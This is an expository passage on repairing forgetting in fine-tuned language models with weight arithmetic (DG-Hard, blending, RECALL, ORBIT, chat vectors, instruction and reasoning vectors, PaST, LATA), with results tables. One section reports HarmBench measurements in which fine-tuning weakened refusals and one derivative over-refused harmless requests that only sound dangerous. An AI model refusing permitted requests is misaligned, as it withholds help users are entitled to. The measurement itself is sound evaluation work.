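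### DG-Hard: filtering the weight difference

Blending shrinks every part of Δ by the same factor, whether that part carries the new skill or damages an old one. *Spectral Unforgetting*, a preprint from May 2026, proposes a method, DG-Hard, that tries to separate the two. It assumes that training changes each weight matrix in two ways: a few strong, organised changes that carry the new skill, and a large amount of random drift. The drift accumulates because each gradient step uses only a small batch of examples, and nothing in the loss function removes it. DG-Hard keeps the strong changes and discards the rest.

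It handles one weight matrix at a time, in five steps.

1. **Subtract.** Compute Δ = W_ft − W_base.
2. **Decompose.** Apply the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … . Each pattern has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s, called a singular value. If the input to the layer points along v₁, this part of the update shifts the layer's output along u₁ by an amount proportional to s₁.
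3. **Estimate the noise.** Take the median singular value. If only a few patterns carry the skill, the median lies well inside the noise, so it reveals how large the noise is. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns the estimate is σ̂ = median(s) / (μ √max(m, n)), where μ is a known constant that depends on the matrix's shape.
4. **Set the threshold.** Compute τ = ω σ̂ √max(m, n), where ω also depends on the shape and equals 4/√3, or about 2.31, for a square matrix. Gavish and Donoho derived this threshold in 2014. Among all rules that keep some singular values and delete the others, theirs has the smallest expected squared error for recovering a simple signal from random noise in a very large matrix.
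5. **Rebuild.** Delete every pattern with s below τ, add up the remaining ones and add the sum to W_base.

For a square matrix, the third and fourth steps together set the threshold at about 2.86 times the median singular value. Suppose the singular values are 20, 7, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The median is 2 and the threshold is about 5.7, so DG-Hard keeps 20 and 7 at full strength and deletes the other five. A half-and-half blend would instead keep all seven at half strength (10, 3.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5).

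In one matrix from the middle of a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, only 30 of 3,072 singular values were above the threshold. The method needs no examples and no choice of α, and it took at most three minutes per model on one data-centre graphics processor. Parameters that are not in matrices, such as biases, keep their fine-tuned values.

The singular values that DG-Hard discarded from Δ for that Llama matrix were a 94% match to the distribution expected of pure noise. This doesn't prove that they were only noise, since a useful change spread thinly over many patterns could look the same. The researchers concede that DG-Hard deletes such a change along with the noise, and one of their control experiments suggests that this happens. By default, DG-Hard uses a theoretically optimal threshold, which reduced the length of the update to 31% of the original for one fine-tuned model and 19% for another.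 This was too strict for both models. When the researchers adjusted the method to keep 50% and 43% instead, the overall repair score rose from 72.6 to 81.5 for the first and from 79.5 to 90.4 for the second.

### Measured repairs on fourteen fine-tuned models

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, producing a separate model for each task. The tasks included medical exam questions (MedQA), logic puzzles (ReClor), yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) and working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande). The researchers then tested each of the fourteen fine-tuned models on nine benchmarks outside its own task, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

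Testing fourteen derivatives on nine benchmarks gave 126 combinations. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three percentage points in 30 of them, raised it by at least three in 55, and changed it by less than three in 41. Thirteen of the fourteen derivatives lost at least three points on at least one benchmark. Averaging over all nine benchmarks would have hidden most of these losses, because the gains outnumbered them.

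A repair that puts everything back to the base heals all the damage, so healing alone is a poor measure. The study therefore used separate ones:

- healed = (repaired − fine-tuned) / (base − fine-tuned), averaged over the damaged benchmarks;
- preserved = (repaired − base) / (fine-tuned − base), averaged over the benchmarks that fine-tuning happened to improve;
- on-task = repaired / fine-tuned, for the score on the derivative's own task.

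| | Blend at α = 0.5 | DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Damage healed | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Side gains preserved | 55.8% | 73.1% |
| Unchanged benchmarks still within three points of the base | 90.2% | 85.4% |
| On-task score kept | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The two methods restored lost capabilities about equally well, given that the reported margins of error on those figures are four to five points. DG-Hard kept more of the side gains from fine-tuning. Where fine-tuning had raised a benchmark by 20 to 40 points, DG-Hard kept about 80% of the gain and the blend kept about 55%. This is expected, because DG-Hard leaves the strongest patterns alone.

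However, some of those side gains may come from practice with the answer format rather than new ability. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the Qwen base scored 50.6%, and all seven of its derivatives scored between 85% and 89%. Seven unrelated kinds of training are unlikely to have taught the same common sense, but they all trained the model to give short answers from a fixed set, as such tests require.

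DG-Hard's lead also depended on the base model. The researchers gave each repaired derivative a balance score, which combines its average on the nine benchmarks with its score on its own task. DG-Hard scored higher for six of the seven Qwen derivatives and tied for the medical one. Among the Llama derivatives, the plain blend scored higher for four (ReClor, StrategyQA, reading comprehension and textual entailment), DG-Hard scored higher for Winogrande, and the two methods tied for the other two. The Llama margins were at most about two points out of a hundred.

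The results also depended on the size of the loss. In the 19 mild cases, with losses of 3 to 10 points, DG-Hard recovered 74.6% of the loss and the blend 65.1%. In the seven moderate cases, both recovered about 95%. In the three cases with losses of 20 to 40 points, the blend recovered 98.1% and DG-Hard 86.3%. Three cases are a small sample, but they give no reason to prefer DG-Hard, the more elaborate method, for a badly damaged model.

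All fourteen derivatives come from small models, with a single training run for each combination of model and task. The researchers used only α = 0.5 for the blend in this comparison, though the bioacoustic results show how much the best value can vary. Tuning α might have closed part of the gap.

### A medical model that lost grade-school mathematics

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on MedQA caused the largest loss in the study. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

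| Benchmark | Base | Medical fine-tune | Blend at α = 0.5 | DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.0 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 81.6 |
| Math-500 (harder mathematics) | 53.2 | 26.4 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 47.7 | 36.7 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| MedQA (the specialty) | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 |

Averaging the specialized model's weights with the base's raised its GSM8K score from 1.1 to 85.9, closing 92.3% of the gap to the base's 93.0. DG-Hard closed 87.6% of the gap. Both repairs scored above the base on Math-500 and TriviaQA, and neither lowered performance on medical questions. Anyone with a copy of the base could have reversed the specialized model's most severe limitation in minutes.

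The damaged model solved only 1.1% of the grade-school problems but still solved 26.4% of the harder ones, so it can't have forgotten arithmetic. More likely, training on multiple-choice questions had changed how it answered, for example by making it stop working through problems step by step. A habit like that is probably easier to restore than missing knowledge, which may explain why the recovery was so easy.

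### The cost to the specialty

The 97% in the on-task row overstates how much of the specialty the repairs keep, because the base already has some ability at most of these tasks and the measure counts that as retained. Another method in the comparison, which resets 90% of the changed weights to their base values, scored 77.8% on the same measure while keeping almost none of what fine-tuning had taught.

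A stricter measure is the share of the improvement over the base that remains after the repair. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

| Derivative | Base | Fine-tuned | Blend | DG-Hard | Gain kept by blend | Gain kept by DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 | all | all |
| Qwen, Winogrande | 63.9 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 85% | 99% |
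| Llama, Winogrande | 52.1 | 84.4 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 78% | 87% |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 65.2 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 79% | 56% |
| Llama, ReClor | 48.6 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 68% | 61% |

Blending thus removes anywhere from none to about two-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. It removed a third of Llama's gain on logic puzzles, even though fine-tuning on them had not harmed its performance on any of the nine other benchmarks and there was nothing to repair. A developer should therefore find out what a model has lost before blending it.

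### Refusals after the repair

Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. *Spectral Unforgetting* tested whether DG-Hard would also repair this without using any safety data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused on HarmBench, a standard test set, for six of the derivatives.

| Derivative | Base | Fine-tuned | DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
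| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 | 99.5 | 91.5 |

In the four cases where fine-tuning had lowered refusals, DG-Hard recovered more than half of the loss. It also reduced excessive refusals. Fine-tuning Qwen on WikiQA, which trains a model to pick out correct answers to questions, had made it refuse every harmful request, but also 15.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. DG-Hard lowered the second figure to 4.0%, compared with 2.8% for the base model.

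A second test measured how harmful the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning Llama on Winogrande raised its score from 0.048 to 0.140, and DG-Hard lowered it to 0.093, reversing only about half of the increase.

The medical Qwen model is the exception. After the repair, it refused less often than either the base or the fine-tuned model, and its harmfulness rating of 0.013, though still very low, was the highest of the three. Part of this may be noise, since the unmodified Qwen base scored from 95.0% to 97.0% in different rows of the table. Even so, a repair that restores general abilities doesn't guarantee the base's level of safety, so developers have to test safety separately. The study gives no safety figures for plain blending, so we can't tell whether filtering the update is any safer.

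### A different blend for each layer

A single α blends every layer in the same proportion, although fine-tuning tends to change some layers more than others. In *RECALL*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different tasks and found that their early layers still produced similar outputs for the same text, while the later layers had diverged. Their method uses this similarity to set the blend separately for each layer.

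For each layer, they first pick twenty typical examples from the new task's training data. They then pool the examples chosen for all the layers and run them through both models. For each example and each layer, they average the layer's output over all the words to get one list of numbers, r. The similarity of the two models at that layer is the average over the examples of

exp(−‖r_base − r_ft‖² / 2σ²)

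where σ is a scaling factor set to 1. It is 1 if the outputs are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Each model's share in the layer is then proportional to e raised to its similarity with the fine-tuned model, whose similarity with itself is always 1.

For a base and one derivative, this formula limits RECALL to a narrow range of blends, with α between 0.5 and about 0.73. The fine-tuned model's share rises from half, at layers where the two models match completely, to e / (e + 1) where they have nothing in common.

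This small adjustment had a surprisingly large effect when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | Base | Medical fine-tune | Plain average | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (the specialty) | 35.9 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 44.8 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 88.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 70.3 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 50.1 | 31.8 | 23.2 | 43.8 |

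SST-2 has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The medical model's score of 9.9% means that it usually gave neither label, and the plain average gave neither almost every time. As with the Qwen model's mathematics, the problem seems to be the form of the answer, which may be why a modest change in the blend moved the score by 70 points.

The table also shows that a plain average can be worse than both of the models it combines. Across five fine-tuned models, each tested on the four tasks it had not trained for, the mean score was 33.1 without repair, 29.2 after plain averaging and 38.9 with RECALL. These results are hard to reconcile with the healing rates in *Spectral Unforgetting*, though the models, tasks and fine-tuning methods all differed. RECALL was not always better than plain averaging. For the model fine-tuned on RACE, plain averaging raised SST-2 from 18.2%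 to 47.4%, while RECALL raised it only to 34.9%.

### When a blend after training comes too late

Some fine-tuning does more damage than one blend can repair. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma3-1B to recommend products. The model read a list of items a customer had reviewed on Amazon and generated an identifying code for the next one. These codes are unlike ordinary language, and within the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps, the model's average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 35.7% to about 15%, which is what a model with no text ability would score.

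The researchers then blended the finished recommender with the original Gemma at a range of ratios. None was good at both text and recommendation. In terms of the margins above, the text abilities were like the hard maths question, in that no α could restore them without losing the specialty.

ORBIT averages weights during training instead. After each gradient step, it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point by the proportion of weights whose sign has flipped. If that proportion exceeds a set limit, for example 0.7%, it averages the current weights with the original ones and continues training from the result. This halves every weight's distance from its original value. The model learns the new task by repeatedly moving a short way from the original weights, and it never ends a step outside the limit.

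Verma and colleagues compared this with Soup-to-Go, an earlier method that averages on a fixed schedule. The results below are for toys and games. Recall@10 is the percentage of cases in which the customer's actual next product was among the model's top ten suggestions.

| | Text average | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma3-1B | 35.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.6 | 6.57 |
| Averaging every 2,000 steps (Soup-to-Go) | 28.6 | 4.36 |
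| ORBIT, limit of 0.7% | 31.0 | 4.40 |

ORBIT avoided about three-quarters of the loss in text ability but reduced the recommender's accuracy by a third, a much larger drop than with most of the other repairs. The results for beauty products were similar. For sports goods, ORBIT recommended better than the fixed schedule but did worse on text, and with the larger Gemma3-4B the two methods scored almost the same (47.9 and 48.1 on text, 2.58 and 2.54 on recall). Averaging repeatedly seems to matter more than the rule for when to average.

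Verma and colleagues think the single blend failed because the model had forgotten too much by the end of training. The learning rate may also have contributed. Ordinary fine-tuning used a peak rate of 0.02, while ORBIT used a constant 0.001. Larger steps tend to move the weights too far from the base for interpolation to work, so a recommender trained at a lower rate might have blended better.

Only those who control the training can use ORBIT. Someone who downloads a finished recommender of this kind can still average it with its base model, but that failed here.

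## Transplanting instruction-following and reasoning from another model

Averaging a derivative with its base can restore only abilities the base had. A base model that has only been pre-trained contains a great deal of knowledge, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives, so averaging with it won't make a derivative follow instructions or work through a hard problem in steps. Developers add these abilities in post-training, and many publish the weights from before and after. Anyone can then subtract the earlier weights from the later ones and add the difference to a third model.

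This kind of transplant may restore an ability that the third model has lost or add one that it never had. Most published experiments try to add new abilities. If that works, the abilities someone can add to a narrowed derivative are not limited to those it had before.

### The chat vector

Developers who want a model in their own language often take an open, mainly English base model and continue its pre-training on text in that language. The resulting model writes the language fluently but can't hold a conversation. The usual next steps are instruction tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing both steps with arithmetic on the model's weights.

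1. **Train on the new language.** Continue pre-training the base, θ_base, on text in the new language. Call the result θ_CP.
2. **Subtract.** Take the company's own chat version of the same base and compute the chat vector, τ = θ_chat − θ_base.
3. **Add.** The new model is θ_CP + τ.

Since θ_CP is the base plus the changes from language training, the sum is the base plus two task vectors, one for the language and one for chat.

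Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 together with a chat version. They trained the 13-billion-parameter base model on 3.1 billion tokens (word fragments) of Traditional Chinese and then added the chat vector. For comparison, they instruction-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers written by GPT-4. They also tried the vector on Chinese-LLaMA, another group's model, which already had an instruction-tuned version. GPT-4 then scored each model's answers to 80 questions in Chinese from 0 to 10.

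| | Traditional Chinese Llama 2 | Chinese-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pre-training + chat vector | 7.03 | 7.07 |
| Chinese pre-training, then instruction tuning | 6.13 | 7.58 |
| Chinese pre-training, then instruction tuning + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.86 |
| Llama 2 chat, then Chinese pre-training and instruction tuning | 6.46 | not tested |

The chat vector scored higher than ordinary instruction tuning on one model and lower on the other, so it was not a clear improvement, but it took less compute. Combining the two gave the highest score on both models.

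The models in the last two rows both include Meta's chat training and the Chinese training, in a different order, and the one that received the chat vector last scored almost a point higher. The Chinese training had evidently weakened the chat ability of the model that started with Meta's chat training. In one sample conversation, that model forgot an instruction to remember the words "lightning bolt", while the model with the vector added last recalled them. The Chinese tuning data contained no conversations of more than one exchange, so the ability to recall earlier exchanges must have come from Meta's training.

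The method also worked in Korean, where a model scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with ordinary fine-tuning. Breeze, a Chinese model derived from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, needed an adjustment because its developers had changed the vocabulary, so its input and output layers no longer matched the donor's. Huang and colleagues left those layers unchanged and added the vector at half strength to all the others. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the developers' own instruction-tuned version.

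### What the chat vector damaged

The clearest side effect was that models answered Chinese questions in English. With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA answered in Chinese on only 65.0% of the 80 questions and 20.9% of a separate set of safety questions. Llama 2's chat training was mostly in English, so the vector apparently transferred a tendency to reply in English as well as a tendency to reply helpfully.

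GPT-4's scores don't reflect much of this. If GPT-4 had given every Chinese answer a 10 and every English answer a zero, Chinese-LLaMA would have averaged 6.5. It averaged 7.07, so GPT-4 must have given some credit to answers in the wrong language. A Chinese reader might have found the model less useful than the table suggests.

Halving the vector brought the share of Chinese answers back to 100%, but the score fell to 4.61. Halving hurt the instruction-tuned version much less. It answered entirely in Chinese and scored 7.89, probably because it could already follow instructions to some extent and needed less from the donor.

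Huang and colleagues also checked for forgetting, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. After Chinese pre-training and ordinary instruction tuning, the model scored 1.64 on the English version of the questions. With the chat vector instead of instruction tuning, it scored 7.04, close to the original chat model's 7.91. Their test of factual knowledge is less informative because all three versions of the Chinese model scored between 25.9% and 27.3% on four-option questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

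All of these abilities came from the vector, because the Chinese base models had never been able to chat. The vector also made the models refuse inappropriate requests. Huang and colleagues had no model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback in Chinese, and they say it remains unclear whether the vector can fully replace that step.

### Instruction residuals

A company may also want to update a model that already follows instructions, for instance by training it on recent news. Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured how this affects Llama 3 8B. They collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024. They then continued pre-training both the base model and Meta's instruction-tuned version on up to a billion tokens from these articles. Finally, they computed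 the "instruction residual", another name for the chat vector, from Meta's original two models and added it to the base model they had trained on news.

The table shows results on IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

| New tokens | None | 100 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
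|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, trained on news | 9.06 | 8.69 | 9.61 | 9.80 |
| Instruction-tuned model, trained on news | 35.30 | 29.21 | 26.80 | 22.55 |
| Base, trained on news, + residual | – | 37.52 | 36.78 | 37.52 |
| Advantage of adding the residual | – | 8.31 | 9.98 | 14.97 |

The instruction-tuned model lost more of its ability with each increase in news text and had lost over a third of it after a billion tokens. The models with the residual stayed slightly above Meta's original and did about equally well at every size, so the growing advantage in the last row comes from the instruction-tuned model's decline. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the advantage grew from 2.8 to 4.0 to 5.1 points.

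Jindal and colleagues describe this as restoring instruction-following, but they added the residual to a base model they had trained on the news, not to the model that had lost the ability. The damaged model already contains the instruction change, so adding the residual to it would apply that change twice. Someone who has only the damaged model would do better to blend it with Meta's original instruction-tuned version.

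Adding the residual did not fully restore performance on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Jindal and colleagues used a lenient score, which requires only the right number, and a strict score, which also requires a set answer format. Meta's instruction-tuned model got 75% on both. The base model, trained on a billion tokens of news and then given the residual, got 73.2% on the lenient score but only 49.5% on the strict one, lower than the 55.4% of the damaged instruction-tuned model. News training had also lowered the base model's own strict score from 49.2% to 39.0%, so part of the problem existed before the residual was added.

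None of the benchmarks tests knowledge of the news, either, so the results show that the model kept its general knowledge but not whether adding the residual disturbed what it had just learned.

### A residual for a specialized derivative

Jindal and colleagues also tried the residual on DocChat, which the chip company Cerebras had made by fine-tuning the Llama 3 base to answer questions about documents. This is close to the hospital's situation, with a narrow model built on a public base and a general instruction-tuned version of the same base available for download.

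| Benchmark | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 Instruct | DocChat | DocChat + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 9.1 | 35.3 | 20.9 | 32.9 |
| GSM8K (lenient) | 49.6 | 75.1 | 57.1 | 78.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 75.8 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 73.2 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 71.3 |

Adding a single residual to DocChat closed most of the gap in instruction-following and raised its mathematics score by 21 points. A residual from the newer Llama 3.1 raised its IFEval score further, to 39.7. DocChat was built from the base model and never went through Meta's instruction tuning, so the residuals again brought in abilities from another model rather than restoring lost ones.

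The losses in the last two rows came from the donor. Meta's instruction tuning had lowered Llama 3's HellaSwag score by about three and a half points, and DocChat's score fell to the donor's level after the addition.

Jindal and colleagues did not test whether the repaired DocChat could still answer questions about documents as well as before, so a developer who depends on that skill would have to check it before using the model. The method also requires both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the donor model, so it can't be used if a company publishes only the instruction-tuned one.

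### Reasoning vectors

Instruction-following is partly a matter of style. Reasoning seems harder to transplant, because developers usually have to train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to extract it from a pair of public Qwen2.5 models. Both had trained on the same GSM8K problems. One had learned by copying worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other had also gone through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a problem and training favours the better ones. The reasoning vector is

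v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Subtracting the supervised model, rather than the base, from the model trained with reinforcement learning is meant to cancel whatever both learned from the problems themselves and keep only what reinforcement learning added. Zbeeb and colleagues added v at full strength to the ordinary Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models and tested each resulting model with and without the words "Think step by step" in the prompt.

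| | 1.5B before | + vector | + vector and prompt | 7B before | + vector | + vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard (logic puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

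Zbeeb and colleagues report a gain of 4.9 points on GSM8K for the smaller model. But this compares a model with both the vector and the prompt to one with neither, and the table has no result for the unmodified model with the prompt. The vector alone added 2.6 points. The 12.3-point gain on logic puzzles also combines the vector and the prompt, though the vector alone added 10.2 points. The larger model gained only 0.9 points from the vector on those puzzles, so the smaller model's large gain may have depended on its very low starting score.

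The starting scores are another reason for caution. Jindal and colleagues tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt and got 56.9%, which is higher than Zbeeb and colleagues got with the vector and the prompt together. A better prompt may therefore raise the score more than the transplant does, and some of the vector's benefit may overlap with the benefit of better prompting.

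Two further tests suggest that the vector carries something relevant. Adding it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 3.7 points on versions of GSM8K with larger numbers, irrelevant digits or shuffled sentences. Subtracting it lowered accuracy on the ordinary version from 45.1% to 33.4%, but subtracting a random vector of the same length might also have lowered accuracy, and there was no such comparison. All the results come from single runs, and the unmodified model's score differs by 0.6 points between two of the tables.

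The target models could already reason to some extent, so the vector strengthened an existing ability. The only measured loss was 1.5 points on science questions in the larger model, and the prompt more than made up for it.

### Reasoning for a Japanese model

In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a simpler subtraction and a much harder test. They subtracted the weights of a Qwen model from those of s1-32B, a derivative of that model that had learned to reason from 1,000 worked examples, without reinforcement learning. They then added the difference to EZO, a Japanese derivative of Qwen, and tested the result on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), in English and in Japanese.

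| | Correct in Japanese | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| EZO | 4 | 7 |
| EZO + 0.25 × vector | 6 | 8 |
| EZO + 0.5 × vector | 7 | 13 |
| EZO + full vector | 10 | 16 |
| The donor, s1-32B | 9 | 14 |

The steady rise is encouraging, but the grading was very lenient. Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, and a model trained to reason at length writes many such numbers before its final answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer responses. The advantage over the donor is also only one or two problems in a single run.

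The transfer added long-form reasoning to a model that had shown no more of it than plain Qwen. Oguchi and colleagues did not test EZO's general Japanese afterwards, so it is unknown whether the transfer weakened its specialty. Chinese-LLaMA's English replies suggest that this test was needed.

### PaST: adding a skill after new knowledge

Fine-tuning a model on documents often gives it the facts without the ability to use them. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, give the example of a model that had memorised the names and functions of a set of online tools. When a tool reported that an Instagram account was private, the model started calling tools that didn't exist. Their method, PaST (Parametric Skill Transfer), gets the missing skill from reinforcement learning on other documents.

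1. **Teach the source facts.** Fine-tune a model on documents from a source subject, giving θ_S,sft.
2. **Teach the skill.** Continue from there with reinforcement learning on questions or tasks about those documents, giving θ_S,rl.
3. **Subtract.** The skill vector is v = θ_S,rl − θ_S,sft.
4. **Teach the target facts.** Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on documents from the target subject, giving θ_T,sft.
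5. **Add.** The final model is θ_T,sft + v.

Because the second source model was trained from the first with reinforcement learning, subtracting the first from the second leaves exactly what reinforcement learning changed. Tang and colleagues describe the source models in *Reasoning Vectors* as two separate branches from one base model. If so, adding the difference between them also subtracts whatever the supervised branch had learned.

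For question answering, Tang and colleagues extracted the vector in two rounds. In the second round, they fine-tuned the original model on new documents, added the first round's vector and resumed reinforcement learning, so that the skill could not depend on the facts in the first batch of documents. The Qwen2.5-7B models had no access to the documents during testing, so they had to answer from their weights.

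| Test | Fine-tuned on target documents | + skill vector |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| SQuAD, 200 passages | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| LooGLE (long documents) | 30.1 | 38.1 |
| ToolBench (using online tools) | 21.9 | 32.2 |

The gain on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, shrank as the number of passages grew. With 200 passages, a model without the skill vector but with extra training text written by GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher (59.4) than the model with the vector. GPT-4.1 also supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning and graded the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that this grader accepts.

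ToolBench is a more demanding test of transfer. The reinforcement learning used only tools for finding information about films, yet success rose in all twenty of the other categories. Tool use almost disappeared in the five-way merges by Cai and colleagues, but the ToolBench experiment was a much easier case because the researchers added one skill to a model they had prepared in the same way as the donor.

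The controls on LooGLE, run on ten of its documents, show how much the order matters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the target documents only | 32.9 |
| Fine-tune the source reinforcement-learning model on the target documents | 30.3 |
| Add the skill vector, then fine-tune on the target documents | 36.5 |
| Fine-tune on the target documents, then add the skill vector | 44.6 |
| Fine-tune, then 25 steps of reinforcement learning on the target documents | 38.2 |
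| Fine-tune, then 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the target documents | 46.2 |

As with Llama 2 in Chinese and Llama 3 on the news, the model retained the skill best when the researchers added it after the other training. Adding the vector worked almost as well as 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the target documents, which took 91 minutes per document on eight data-centre processors. Creating the vector also requires reinforcement learning, but only once, because the vector can be reused.

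PaST's main experiments measure only the skill that Tang and colleagues wanted to transfer, so they would not have detected any damage to other abilities.

### Whether knowledge and skill occupy separate directions

Tang and colleagues explain their results by the near-perpendicular directions of the weight changes from learning documents and from reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about −0.002 on all three benchmarks. The team takes this as evidence that knowledge and skill are separable.

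They support this with a short derivation for one layer. Let A be the weight change from learning documents and B the change from reinforcement learning. For an input x, the two changes add xA and xB to the layer's output. If inputs vary equally in every direction, with variance σ², the average overlap between these additions is

E[(xA) · (xB)] = σ² Σ A_ij B_ij

The sum on the right is zero when A and B are perpendicular, so on average the two signals do not overlap within that layer. Real inputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly, though, and later layers can mix signals that were perpendicular when they left an earlier one.

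The comparison figures weaken the explanation further. Two updates from learning different documents had a cosine of 0.031, and two from reinforcement learning had a cosine of 0.026. Both are more than ten times as large as the figure for knowledge and skill, so the cases do differ. But a cosine of 0.031 is an angle of about 88 degrees, which is also nearly perpendicular. Almost any two updates would be this close to perpendicular, including pairs that do badly when merged. The accuracy scores are much better evidence that the transplant works.

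### Weighting layers to separate task skill from instruction-following

A donor's task vector may contain more than the desired skill. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* that fine-tuning an instruction-following model for mathematics also reinforces its instruction-following. Adding several such vectors would then add the instruction-following component repeatedly and make the merged model worse. Their method, LATA, tries to reduce this component layer by layer.

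1. Compute the instruction vector, τ_instr = θ_instruct − θ_base.
2. Compute the specialist's whole distance from the base, τ_complex = θ_specialist − θ_base.
3. In each layer, measure the cosine similarity between the two.
4. Rank the layers from most to least similar. Multiply each layer of the task vector, θ_specialist − θ_instruct, by a weight that rises with its rank.
5. Add the weighted vector to the target model.

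For a model with 32 layers, the simplest rule ranks the layers from most to least similar to the instruction vector and multiplies the change in the layer ranked r by r/32. The most similar layer then keeps 1/32 of its change, and the least similar keeps all of it. A gentler rule multiplies by log₃₂ r instead, so the layer ranked 16th keeps 80% of its change rather than 50%.

This probably does not isolate instruction-following. The second vector is the sum of the instruction vector and the task vector, so it will resemble the instruction vector in any layer that specialist training barely changed. High similarity may only mean that the task vector is small in that layer. In that case, LATA mostly preserves the layers that changed most and shrinks the rest.

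Chen and colleagues merged a specialized mathematics model and a specialized programming model into instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval.

| | Plain addition | LATA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, λ = 0.5: mathematics | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemma, λ = 0.5: programming | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Gemma, λ = 1: mathematics | 72.5 | 83.2 |
| Gemma, λ = 1: programming | 57.9 | 62.8 |
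| Llama, λ = 0.5: mathematics | 66.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama, λ = 0.5: programming | 34.2 | 24.4 |

LATA's large advantage for Gemma at λ = 1 may simply come from making a much smaller change than plain addition at the same setting, because its linear weights average about one half. Plain addition at λ = 0.5 is a fairer match, and it scored slightly higher than LATA on both subjects. For Llama, LATA raised the mathematics score by eight points and lowered the programming score by almost ten.

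LATA is a way of importing skills with less interference, though it still did some damage, most clearly to Llama's programming. Chen and colleagues assessed the merged models' general quality by how well they predicted Wikipedia text. LATA usually did better, but predicting Wikipedia text doesn't test whether a model follows instructions, so it remains unproven that LATA separates task skills from instruction-following.

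### Carrying the chat vector across architectures

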